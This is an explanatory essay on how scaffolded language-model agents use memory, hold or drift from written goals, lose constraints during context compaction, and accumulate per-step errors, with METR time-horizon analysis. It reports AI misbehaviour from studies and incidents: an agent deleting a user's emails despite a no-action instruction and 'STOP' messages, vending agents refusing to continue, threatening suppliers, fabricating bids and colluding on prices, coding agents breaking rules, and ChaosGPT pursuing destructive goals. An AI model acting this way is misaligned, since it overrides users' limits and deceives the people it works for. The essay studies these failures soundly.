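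If a model leaves something out of its notes, a better model can't recover it from them later. Peng had three models write memory stores from the same conversation, then had each model answer questions from every store. With Zep, a system that records facts as a graph, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 87% correctly from its own store but only 45% from the one written by GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model. GPT-4o-mini scored 43% from its own store and 66% from the Opus one. The differences were smaller with Mem0, another memory system, and the experiment used a single conversation. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) also found that most of the models reading the notes were more accurate overall with those written by GPT-5.6 Luna than with those by other models.

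A scaffold can avoid choosing what to save by saving everything. *DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) tests agents on coding tasks that depend on information from an earlier session. In a typical task, a reviewer has already asked for an exact marker in all future exports from a module, and the agent passes only if its new code contains that marker. The agent passed 11.7% of the tasks without memory, 45.6% with a plain word-for-word log of earlier events, and 46.1% with a more elaborate system of typed notes. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from having a record at all. But the agent still failed over half the tasks, and a complete log gives the model more to sort through.

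### Which note is current

Old notes cause the most trouble when the facts have changed. *MINTEval* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 15,600 questions about histories in which facts keep changing. The histories, which averaged 86 updates each, were simple stories about people and objects, long conversations, successive versions of Wikipedia articles, and changes to software projects. Seven systems averaged 27.9% accuracy. They did best on questions about the latest state of something (47.5%), worse on questions that combined several facts (26.5%), and worst on questions about an earlier state (21.0%).

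The best system, MemAgent, scored 33.4%. It was given each question before it took its notes, an advantage that an agent on a two-day job lacks.

Lee and colleagues traced the errors of four systems on the Wikipedia questions. The necessary evidence reached the answering model in only 58.3% of cases, and mistakes in using that evidence lowered accuracy by another 25.2 percentage points. Two of the memory systems could add, edit or delete notes, but additions made up 88% of one system's operations and 66% of the other's, so new versions accumulated beside the old ones.

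These figures come from fairly small models. Most of the note-taking models had between 4 and 14 billion parameters, and the main answering model could read 65,000 tokens, less than the average history in three of the four subject areas. The 27.9% is therefore not an estimate of how the strongest models of late 2026 would score. Still, SimpleMem, the one system that used a somewhat stronger commercial model throughout, reached only 30.3%, because it compressed its notes so heavily that they no longer showed which revision each fact came from.

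*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) isolates one cause of memory failure, which is that outdated and current notes can match a question equally well. For example, an agent might store a note that the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for one team, and later a note that he rides for another. When a user asks which team he rides for now, both notes are equally good matches. On 468 real facts that had changed, similarity search put an outdated version first 53% of the time. Sorting the two closest matches by date put the current version first in 92.5% of cases, which looks like a simple fix in ordinary code.

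Ranking the current note first is less effective than it looks, because the answering model still receives the outdated ones. Murshed compared two ways of storing facts that returned the same top note for every question. One kept outdated versions further down the list, and the other removed them. When the notes showed no dates, removing the old versions improved accuracy by 29.5 points for one answering model and 65.6 for another. Removing them requires recognising that two notes concern the same fact. Matching exact names does this almost perfectly when every note uses the full name. When later notes used short forms such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard, the share of questions for which this method put the current fact first fell from 97% to 17%.

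An outdated note can be worse than no note. Zhang and colleagues tested agents with and without documentation for the programming library Torch. The agents passed 75.6% of tasks with the right version of the documentation, 71.1% with none and 37.8% with the wrong version. Asking agents to reconsider doesn't reliably help either. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) found that asking "Are you sure?" made them worse at choosing between old and updated memories.

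### Working from a long history

Web agents provide the best-known evidence that a long history can impair a model's performance. *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 56 tasks on live websites, each split into two parts so that the second depended on a detail from the first. For example, an agent might have to find hotels near an airport, then restaurants near "that airport". Between the two parts, the researchers inserted records of unrelated tasks until the history reached 25,000 to 150,000 tokens.

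With nothing inserted, the models succeeded 40 to 50% of the time. At 150,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 fell from 44.4% to 2.7%, but o4-mini, which was trained to reason at length before answering, fell only from 46.2% to 21.2%. The often-repeated figure of "under 10%" therefore doesn't apply to every model. Asking the model to summarise the relevant history before each action helped modestly.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) repeats the headline figure and attributes the failures mainly to lost objectives and loops, not to failed retrieval. But in the original results, agents failed even to return to the right website in 40 to 72% of attempts, depending on the model, and often carried on with the most recent unrelated task instead. In such cases, it is hard to tell whether the agent failed to find the right memory or lost the objective.

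All four models in that experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are much better at finding facts in a long text, but finding a fact is easier than acting on it. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models with near-perfect scores on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, scored only 40 to 60% on *MemoryArena* (2026), where later parts of a web or planning task depend on what the agent learned earlier. Huang and colleagues found that retrieving more notes improved answers to questions but could hurt agents playing the household-chores game on which Yao and colleagues tested ReAct. The model Huang's group examined paid less attention to its current surroundings as the retrieved text grew.

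### The same folder with a better model

Attaching memory to a model takes little code and can produce large gains, but their size depends on the model. Peng put the whole conversation in a file and gave the file to Claude Code, with its usual tools for opening and searching files. When the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, it almost never opened the file and answered 29% of the questions correctly. With the same file and tools, it answered 97% correctly when it ran on Claude Opus 5.5.

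Jayaram and colleagues saw a milder version of this. DeepSeek-V3.2 did best with all its lessons, whereas the weaker gpt-oss-120b did best with about 29 selected ones. Gemma-4-31B hardly benefited. On the hardest tasks, gpt-oss-120b did poorly whatever notes it had. The researchers advise other teams to expect memory to help a model complete tasks it narrowly fails, but not tasks it has no ability to do.

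This supports the competence reply for any given model, since a folder of notes doesn't supply the judgement to use it. It offers less reassurance about future models. A model must read well to recognise that a new note replaces an old one, but it needs no preference about what happens in the world. The models in these experiments had all been trained further, beyond text prediction, so the results don't directly measure how well a pure predictor would keep notes. But a developer who makes a non-agentic model better at understanding long, contradictory records also makes it better at using any memory that someone else attaches to it.

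## How a written task serves as a goal, and how it drifts

Memory lets a scaffolded agent carry work forward, but the task string determines what the work is, such as "Move all 60 modules from the old date library to the new one." Nothing else in the basic loop represents a goal.

### What one sentence does

The task string works mainly by changing the model's predictions. At step t, the model produces an output with probability p(output | g, hₜ), where g is the task string and hₜ is the history of the run so far. As long as g stays in the prompt, it affects every prediction in the run. For example, if the task is to replace a date library, the model is more likely at every turn to output the commands that a person doing that job would type.

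The model also derives subgoals from the string. The request above doesn't mention tests, but programmers usually run the tests after replacing a library, so the model is likely to output a command that runs them. If a test fails, the immediate aim becomes finding out why, although nobody specified that in advance.

The scaffold can check progress against the written task. A line of code can count the files that still use the old library and send the model back to work until none remain. For tasks that are harder to measure, a second model can compare the request with the results. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) used a cruder method when it had agents reproduce machine-learning papers. Whenever the model wrote a message without a tool call, the scaffold replied that it should take the next step and had plenty of time left. Agents tend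 to stop early on this task, so the scaffold supplied some of the persistence.

Because the goal is text, anyone who can edit the prompt can replace it. People usually used Auto-GPT to develop a business idea step by step. According to Know Your Meme, a YouTube channel posted a video of a modified version called ChaosGPT on 5 April 2023, six days after Auto-GPT appeared on GitHub. The Decoder reports that ChaosGPT ran on GPT-3.5, with the character of a power-hungry, manipulative AI and goals that included destroying humanity, global dominance and immortality. The agent looked up nuclear weapons, tried to recruit other AI agents and posted on Twitter. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* reports that its total effect on the world was two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

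As the scaffolding argument predicts, changing the goal required no retraining. It also made the model no better at research or persuasion, as the competence reply predicts.

One can describe ChaosGPT as a goal that acquired a model, as well as the reverse. Mateusz Bagiński develops this description in a 2026 essay, *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents*. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith between bacteria, which reproduce with their own machinery, and viruses, which rely on the machinery of a cell. An agent with a "goal-shaped hole" is complete except for its goal, and starts work when someone specifies one. Bagiński uses "scaffolded agent" for the opposite case, a goal plus whatever lets it connect to machinery that can pursue it. He isn't sure that this should be called an agent, and suggests "scaffolded optimizer" as a less committal name.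 Most writers use "scaffolded agent" for the model and scaffold together.

The comparison with a virus is useful because a written goal can outlast any particular model. ChaosGPT's instructions would fit in a text message, and anyone could paste them into a scaffold that runs a much better model. Unlike a virus, which has proteins that attach to cells, a written goal cannot attach itself to anything and depends on a person or program to copy it.

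### What the string leaves out

A task string contains only a small part of what its author wants. The task "replace the date library", for example, doesn't forbid deleting failing tests or spending $10,000 on model calls. The model has to infer such limits from what people usually want in similar situations. More capable models are generally better at this.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested models as managers of a simulated investment fund. One version of the prompt told the model to maximise profits without saying that it had to use its entire budget, including stocks the fund already held. With this prompt, GPT-5-mini often pursued the goal incompletely after taking over the fund from another model. It pursued the goal consistently when the prompt stated the requirement. Menon and colleagues suggest that the model may have been unsure what its instructions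 meant, or may have read them in a way that suited preferences it already had.

An agent that fills a gap badly can still be following its task string. In goal drift, the agent's behaviour moves away from the string during a run. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, designed the simulated fund to measure this. The model manages a portfolio for a firm called Apex Capital, and each step represents one quarter. Its task string sets a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Some stocks suit that goal and others suit the rival goal of making a profit, so each purchase shows which goal the agent is serving. During the run, the agent receives news of more successful competitors and emails from unhappy stakeholders. None of these messages contains a direct instruction to change its goal.

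The drift score compares each run with a baseline run that has no such pressure. Let φ_b be the share of its available budget that the agent puts into the right stocks in the baseline run, and φ_e the share under pressure. The score is

GD = max(0, φ_b − φ_e).

For example, an agent that puts 80% of its budget into the right stocks in the baseline run and 60% under pressure scores 0.2.

The test used four models from 2024, and all of them drifted. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores after 30 quarters ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the low-emissions goal. Adding a few sentences that described the assigned goal as the agent's "one and only goal", with an instruction to ignore the other goal, removed most of the drift. Messages influenced the agents most when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty. For instance, a plea on behalf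 of a pension fund had more effect than a blunt demand.

### Subgoals and imitation

An agent spends much of its time on subgoals and has to drop each one once it has served its purpose. Arike and colleagues tested this by telling agents to make money until the fund's assets reached a certain size, and then return to cutting emissions. The agents had to check the fund's size for themselves.

GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of making money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never received a drift score above zero in 240 runs, some of which had 64 quarters of making money before the switch. The models were generally worse at reversing earlier purchases than at making new ones. They bought low-emission stocks with new money but kept many high-emission stocks that their instructions told them to sell.

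Drift may occur because the task string makes up a shrinking share of the context. If the string has g tokens and each turn adds d, its share after n turns is g/(g + dn). With a 100-token string and 2,000 tokens added per turn, the share is about a thousandth after 50 turns. To test this explanation, Arike and colleagues replaced the money-making phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Most drift scores fell sharply, so distance from the instruction explains little of the drift by itself.

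Imitation explained more of the drift. In another test, the researchers kept the messages the agent had received but replaced each of its own past actions with a meaningless sentence. The more of these sentences the history contained, the more often the models continued in the same way instead of using their tools. The models that did this most had generally drifted most in the original experiment, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the result only suggestive.

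One would expect a text predictor to drift from its written goal. If a fund manager has bought high-emission stocks for 32 quarters, that is strong evidence that the manager will buy more, even if the first line of the transcript states a different goal. In Andreas's terms, the model infers an author from the text so far, which includes the author's conduct. Training to follow instructions counteracts this by giving the first line more influence. A pure predictor may therefore be more prone to drift than the assistants in these experiments.

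### Continuing another agent's run

If imitation causes drift, an agent should be able to start drifting after reading another agent's history. Menon and colleagues tested this with newer models, up to GPT-5.1. On their own, these models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. They then had the models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, with its whole history in their context.

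Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction and generally went further. The versions of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the right goal. When the inherited history included 32 quarters spent on a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten quarters. Many of the others made the same mistake as the older models: they invested new money correctly but left the old investments alone.

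The effect depends heavily on the setting. Menon and colleagues ran a similar experiment in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones and faced pressure to rank them by medical need instead. Most models given GPT-4o mini's history in this setting recovered well. Sorting a queue gives an agent fewer ways to go wrong than managing a portfolio, and the histories may also have been shorter.

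Agents fairly often start with a record of earlier work. A company may start a job with a cheap model and switch to a better one when the first gets stuck, or give a new session the notes from an old one. The better model then receives a record of what went wrong, which can help it avoid the same mistakes but can also lead it to imitate them.

### What compaction drops

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. This instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," she wrote in a post that Willison quotes.

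The agent began clearing out old emails and kept going despite a series of messages from Yue, the last of which read "STOP OPENCLAW". The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says that the agent deleted hundreds of emails and that she had to intervene physically to stop it. The explanation for the lost instruction is Yue's own, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, and it doesn't account for the agent's failure to obey her later messages.

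Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with an agent running on gpt-oss-120b. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing without permission in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, a scripted message prompted it to continue but did not authorise any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. The summary had kept the user's restriction in only 25 sessions, and had often changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them. The agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the restriction was kept (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). Repeating the restriction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

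Salle and colleagues found the same kind of loss with stronger models and longer tasks. Their agents had to rebuild an existing program from scratch under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. The rules appeared only in the first message. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the scaffold's summary prompt contained an explicit request for constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

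The agents' scores on these tasks barely changed, because the goal and the work so far survived summarization. Salle and colleagues examined 269 constraints from 44 real conversations between users and coding agents. Summaries dropped 6% of the statements about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. In the two-day job of replacing a date library, the warning about the export module is the kind of statement dropped most often. A model can keep working without that warning as long as it still knows what it is building.

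Compaction doesn't cause every broken rule. The agents that cheated in the program-rebuilding task started doing so before the first summary. An agent that is already breaking a rule may also be less likely to include that rule in a summary.

Norms learned in training survive compaction much better than rules given only in the prompt. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models two kinds of rules: arbitrary company policies, such as not emailing anyone outside the firm, and safety norms that models often follow anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. No model broke a rule while it was in view. After compaction, violations rose by 50 percentage points for the company policies and by 6 for the safety norms. A model with no trained preferences about the effects of its outputs would lack this protection, so its restrictions would all have to be in the prompt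 or in code that limits what it can do.

Compaction loss is fairly easy to reduce. Wang and colleagues had a separate program extract the user's constraints and attach them to every summary, which preserved over 90% of them. Without it, the summarisers they tested kept an average of 17%. A scaffold can also exclude the original task string from compaction. Neither measure does much about imitation, because an agent can follow the example of its own history even when the task string is in its context.

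### A year of selling snacks

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) is a business simulation in which every step is easy but it is hard to keep going. The agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. It emails suppliers, sets prices, arranges restocking and pays a daily fee of $2. A run can last 2,000 messages and typically uses about 25 million tokens. The agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, plus any notes it looks up.

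Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs, compared with $844 for a person who played once. But every model had runs that went badly wrong, and Sonnet sold nothing in its worst run. Many of these failures began when the agent misunderstood a supplier's email giving an expected delivery date and tried to stock the machine before the goods had arrived.

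| Model | What the agent believed | What it did next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | The business had failed | Announced its closure, reported the $2 fee to the FBI as a crime and refused to continue |
| o3-mini | Its goods had arrived and something was blocking them | Looked for someone to fix the problem, and later wrote its tool calls as ordinary sentences for about 1,300 messages |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | The supplier had taken its money and sent nothing | Sent daily legal threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second |
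| Gemini 2.0 Flash | The business had failed | Wrote stories about its own despair, then noticed the date on an email and resumed sales |

A person could have recovered by checking the storeroom again later. A full context doesn't explain the breakdowns. Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its context had filled up, and GPT-4o mini did worse when it could see more of its history. The agents may have partly been imitating their own alarmed messages, since each one became part of the history used to produce the next. Whenever an agent stopped using its tools, the scaffold sent it a reminder to continue its mission. Sonnet received this reminder repeatedly and replied that there was no longer a mission to continue. Repeating the goal doesn't help much when the agent is wrong about its situation.

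Newer models can hold the goal for much longer. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version that lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. According to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, Claude Opus 4.6 ended a year with $8,017, Gemini 3 with $5,478 and ChatGPT 5.2 with $3,591. TechRadar attributes Claude's lead to how literally it took the instruction to maximise its bank balance.

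Claude Opus 5 went further in a competitive version in August 2026. It finished with an average of $11,182, but TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it fabricated supplier bids. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the rival agents also tried to coordinate prices by email. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

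The agents were still pursuing the balance they had been told to maximise, so none of this conduct was goal drift. The written task did not include limits on acceptable business, and the agents had to judge those for themselves. As models get better at holding a goal, a larger share of the problem comes from what the goal omits.

An agent can hold a goal and still achieve it poorly. *AutoVend* (2026) extends the task to a network of machines that share a warehouse, where every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five agents tested did worse than a rule-based program for managing stock.

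### Goals that people can read

Two philosophers, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, argued in 2023 that "language agents" should make a catastrophe from misaligned AI much less likely. These agents store their beliefs, desires and plans as text and call a model to reason about them. In a simulated town called Smallville, for example, one such agent had the goal of running for local office and spent the day persuading its neighbours to vote for it.

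Their case rests on comparing language agents with agents that learn their goals from rewards. In one experiment, researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The system learned to flip the red brick over. In another, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys in a setting where keys were scarce. In a setting with plenty of keys, the agent turned out to have the goal of collecting keys as well. The designer of a language agent can instead write "open the chests" and leave out any desire for keys.

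Written goals also make an agent easier to understand, because people can read its beliefs and goals and predict its actions much as they predict one another's. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who multiplied four probabilities (0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95) to get a risk of about 10%. They conclude that the rise of language agents should reduce such estimates by roughly a factor of ten.

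A related argument favours getting agency from scaffolding rather than from further training. A scaffold passes plans and instructions between model calls as text, which makes the system transparent by design. Training could then focus on instilling virtues such as honesty, while the scaffold supplies the goals. However, agents with readable plans could lose out to more general systems with more training, as many carefully structured AI systems have in the past.

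The main objection is that the written task may not be steering the behaviour. The clearest evidence comes from *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026), which gave coding agents a written rule favouring one value over another, then made 12 successive requests. In one project, the rule required the agent to pass on raw user records, while comments in the code argued for privacy. Another project reversed the values, with a rule requiring anonymous records and comments arguing for more useful data.

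GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 often broke the rule that opposed privacy but hardly ever the rule that protected it. GPT-5 mini broke the rule in nearly every case with the comments and never without them. In a different project, its rule favoured speed over repeated security checks, and by step 9 it was breaking the rule every time. A second model read the transcripts and judged these violations deliberate. Grok Code Fast 1 showed the opposite tendency on privacy and sometimes exposed user data that its rule required it to protect.

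Two agents with the same written rule behaved differently because of values that don't appear in any file, even if many people would approve of an agent that refuses to expose personal data. The experiment shows that reading the task string isn't enough to predict what an agent will do. It doesn't show how often such differences arise in ordinary work, because the projects were small and the choices somewhat artificial.

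Other results suggest that drift is easier to detect when goals are readable. When Arike and colleagues asked their agents at the end of a run what goal they were following, the answers closely matched the measured drift, so an overseer could usually have detected it by asking. This test would work less well on Menon's newer models, because several of them named the right goal but failed to act on it. Compaction also leaves a summary that users can read. Anyone who had compared Yue's request with the summary could have noticed a missing instruction, although few users will check summaries in a run of millions of tokens.

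The argument for readable goals is probably strongest for a scaffold around a non-agentic model. If training gave the model no preferences about the world, it has no hidden values to compete with the written task, and the conflict that Saebo and colleagues observed should not arise in the same form. But the prompt would still contain the rest of the history, and the model would tend to imitate it.

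### Who keeps hold of the goal

Drift gives the competence reply some support. A harmful project that takes thousands of steps needs an agent that pursues the same goal throughout, and the agents of 2023 to 2025 often couldn't do this even when the task was running a vending machine. Menon and colleagues point out that drift also limits deception, because an agent that can't keep a goal over a long run can't sustain a long deception. Agents that resist drift lack this limitation and may be harder to correct.

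The support is uneven, though, because compaction mostly preserves an instruction's objective and drops its restrictions. Someone who wants a harmful agent cares mainly about the objective, and can protect it further by repeating it after every summary or starting fresh sessions with a clean history. A careful user also needs the restrictions to survive, and can use the same techniques, but has to anticipate which of many passing remarks will matter.

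Drift also weakens the user's ability to change the goal. Replacing a few lines turned a business agent into ChaosGPT, but that edit came before the run began. Menon and colleagues had agents pursue profit for 15 quarters, then edited the task string to make the goal low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. Their context had the new instruction at the top, followed by 15 quarters of profit-seeking.

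## How a small error rate per step limits the length of a run

An agent can keep its goal throughout a run and still ruin the job with one bad step. While replacing the date library, it might convert 59 modules correctly and then overwrite the customer records that the sixtieth module reads. Longer projects have more steps where this can happen. The competence reply depends heavily on how fast this risk grows with length and how fast better models reduce it.

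### What a 1% error rate does

Suppose that a run has n steps, that each step succeeds independently with probability p, and that a failure at any step ruins the run. The probabilities multiply, so the whole run succeeds with probability pⁿ.

If an agent has a 1% chance of failing at each step, it completes a 100-step run with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so it fails nearly two runs in three.

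The formula also gives the number of steps n that an agent completes with a chosen probability s. Setting pⁿ = s and taking logarithms gives n = ln s / ln p.

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps completed with 80% probability | Steps completed with 50% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 2 | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 223 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 2,231 | 6,931 |

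When the error rate is small, the length at 50% is close to 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length.

If replacing the date library takes ten steps in each of 60 modules, the whole job takes 600 steps. An agent that gets 99% of steps right and one that gets 99.9% right would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but the first would finish the job about once in 400 attempts and the second 55% of the time.

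Per-step error counts only mistakes that affect the outcome. If an agent mistypes a command, reads the error message and retypes the command correctly, the typo doesn't count. An agent that repairs its mistakes therefore has a lower per-step error than its first attempts suggest.

### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, applied this arithmetic to language models in a debate at New York University in March 2023, where he showed a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Autoregressive models, which include today's language models, produce text one token at a time. If every token has some chance of taking the answer off course, and nothing brings it back, the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer.

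*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) notes that this kind of calculation assumes that the chance of an error is constant and independent from step to step, and that the model never corrects itself.

They also use the formula to reach the optimistic conclusion that small gains in accuracy per step can double the length of a run. To go from 64 steps to 128 at a 50% success rate, a model must raise its accuracy per step from 98.9% to 99.5%. Doubling the length again takes only another 0.27 percentage points, and the doubling after that takes about 0.14. On a test of short tasks, progress would seem to be stalling. However, each of these gains halves the error rate, and the formula doesn't show how hard that is to do.

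LeCun's conclusion has not held up well. The agents of late 2026 still produce text one token at a time, yet they complete tasks hundreds of times longer than the best model could when he gave the talk. His formula follows from its assumptions, but developers were able to keep lowering the error rate. Many tokens are also harmless choices of wording, and a model can correct a false statement a few lines after writing it.

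### Errors that breed errors

When an agent fails at a long task, it may have planned badly or made a mistake while carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with integers between −99 and 99. At every turn, they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

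The models tested this way had between 4 and 32 billion parameters and answered directly, without writing out any reasoning. Nearly all were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. If its error rate were constant, it would have to be at least 4.5% per step to produce this result, far higher than its first step suggested. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, although the task needed no extra knowledge.

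Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on, which contradicts the assumption of a constant error rate. The history might have become too long, or the models might have been responding to mistakes in it. To separate these explanations, the researchers wrote artificial histories with a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still nearly perfect, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose.

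Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and making the models larger did not fix it. It resembles the imitation behind goal drift, except that the model continues a pattern of mistakes rather than choices.

Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have this problem. At turn 100, the reasoning versions of Qwen3 were as accurate after a history of only wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. The researchers suggest that the training may have made the models aim for success rather than a likely continuation. Alternatively, old answers may have influenced the models less because they worked out each turn afresh, without seeing their earlier reasoning.

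If the first explanation is right, the remedy is to train the model toward success at tasks, which would make it harder to get a good agent from a pure predictor. If the second is right, a scaffold could do more to help. Removing old turns from the history reduced self-conditioning in models that did not reason first, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve it.

Reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in a single turn. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 could do no more than six at 80% accuracy. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. Under the simple formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps.

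An agent with a command line could write a short script to do these additions without error. The experiment therefore overstates the difficulty of mechanical work. It also leaves out the difficulties of real tasks, where an agent has many possible actions, though it can sometimes undo a mistake. But Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including the household-chores game and shopping site on which Yao and colleagues tested ReAct.

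### How METR measures length

Real work rarely divides into steps of equal size. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has an even chance of success. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the time horizon doesn't measure how long an agent runs.

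METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each task. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. It then puts a model in a scaffold, such as ReAct or Claude Code, and runs it six times on each task.

The last stage is to fit a curve that relates success to length. METR uses a logistic curve,

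P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/T₅₀)^β),

where t is the human time, T₅₀ is the 50% time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the point where the same curve crosses 80%.

The human times are less reliable than they appear. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), METR had no usable measurement for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's figure. The professionals were also new to each task, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new contractor than for someone who knows the project.

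### A half-life for agents

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for METR's results. If an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of human working time, its success rate decays like a radioactive substance:

P(success) = 2^(−t/T₅₀).

This is pⁿ with minutes in place of steps, and T₅₀ is the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of two hours completes half of two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks and an eighth of six-hour tasks. Ord suggested that longer tasks might consist of more subtasks, where failing any one means failing the whole task.

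*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) uses the same formula as a null model for AI performance on a set of mathematical puzzles. It cautions that such puzzles often depend on one correct insight rather than a long, error-free derivation.

Ord's formula can be checked against METR's figures. Setting the success rate to 0.8 gives t = T₅₀ × log₂(1/0.8), so the 80% horizon should be about 0.32 of the 50% horizon. The figures below for o3 and GPT-5 are METR's, as quoted by the forum user tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. METR published the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

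| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 0.07 |
| Half-life model | any | any | 0.32 |

All three ratios are well below the prediction, but the lowest is the least reliable. METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting on 3 March 2026. Two days later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the 80% horizon stayed at 63 minutes, the ratio would be 0.09 for a 50% horizon of 12 hours and 0.20 for one of 5.3 hours.

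The fitting method also affects the ratio. Both horizons come from one logistic curve, so their ratio is 4^(−1/β), where β is the curve's slope. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted an earlier release of METR's data and got steeper curves for o3 and GPT-5. Their slopes imply ratios of 0.27 and 0.29, much closer to Ord's prediction.

Ord gave up the constant half-life in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton's analysis persuaded him by fitting METR's data with a more flexible formula, 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^k), which is the same as the half-life model when k is 1. When k is below 1, the success rate falls quickly at first and then flattens out, as if agents became less likely to fail the further they got. Hamilton found k values of about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people.

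With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 0.15 times the 50% horizon, which is closer to most of METR's published figures. This flatter curve also predicts a higher success rate on very long tasks. At four times the 50% horizon, it predicts 20% success, compared with 6% under the half-life model.

### Tasks of the same length

Tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI, so the curve doesn't show that an agent makes fewer mistakes as it works through a task.

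A made-up example shows how the curve can mislead. Suppose an agent has a constant half-life of 8 hours on half of all tasks and 30 minutes on the rest. It never becomes more reliable during a task, but across the whole collection it succeeds at about 50% of 90-minute tasks and 80% of 20-minute tasks, almost exactly METR's figures for o3. The harder tasks, with the 30-minute half-life, account for most of the failures at short lengths, and the easier tasks account for most of the successes at long lengths.

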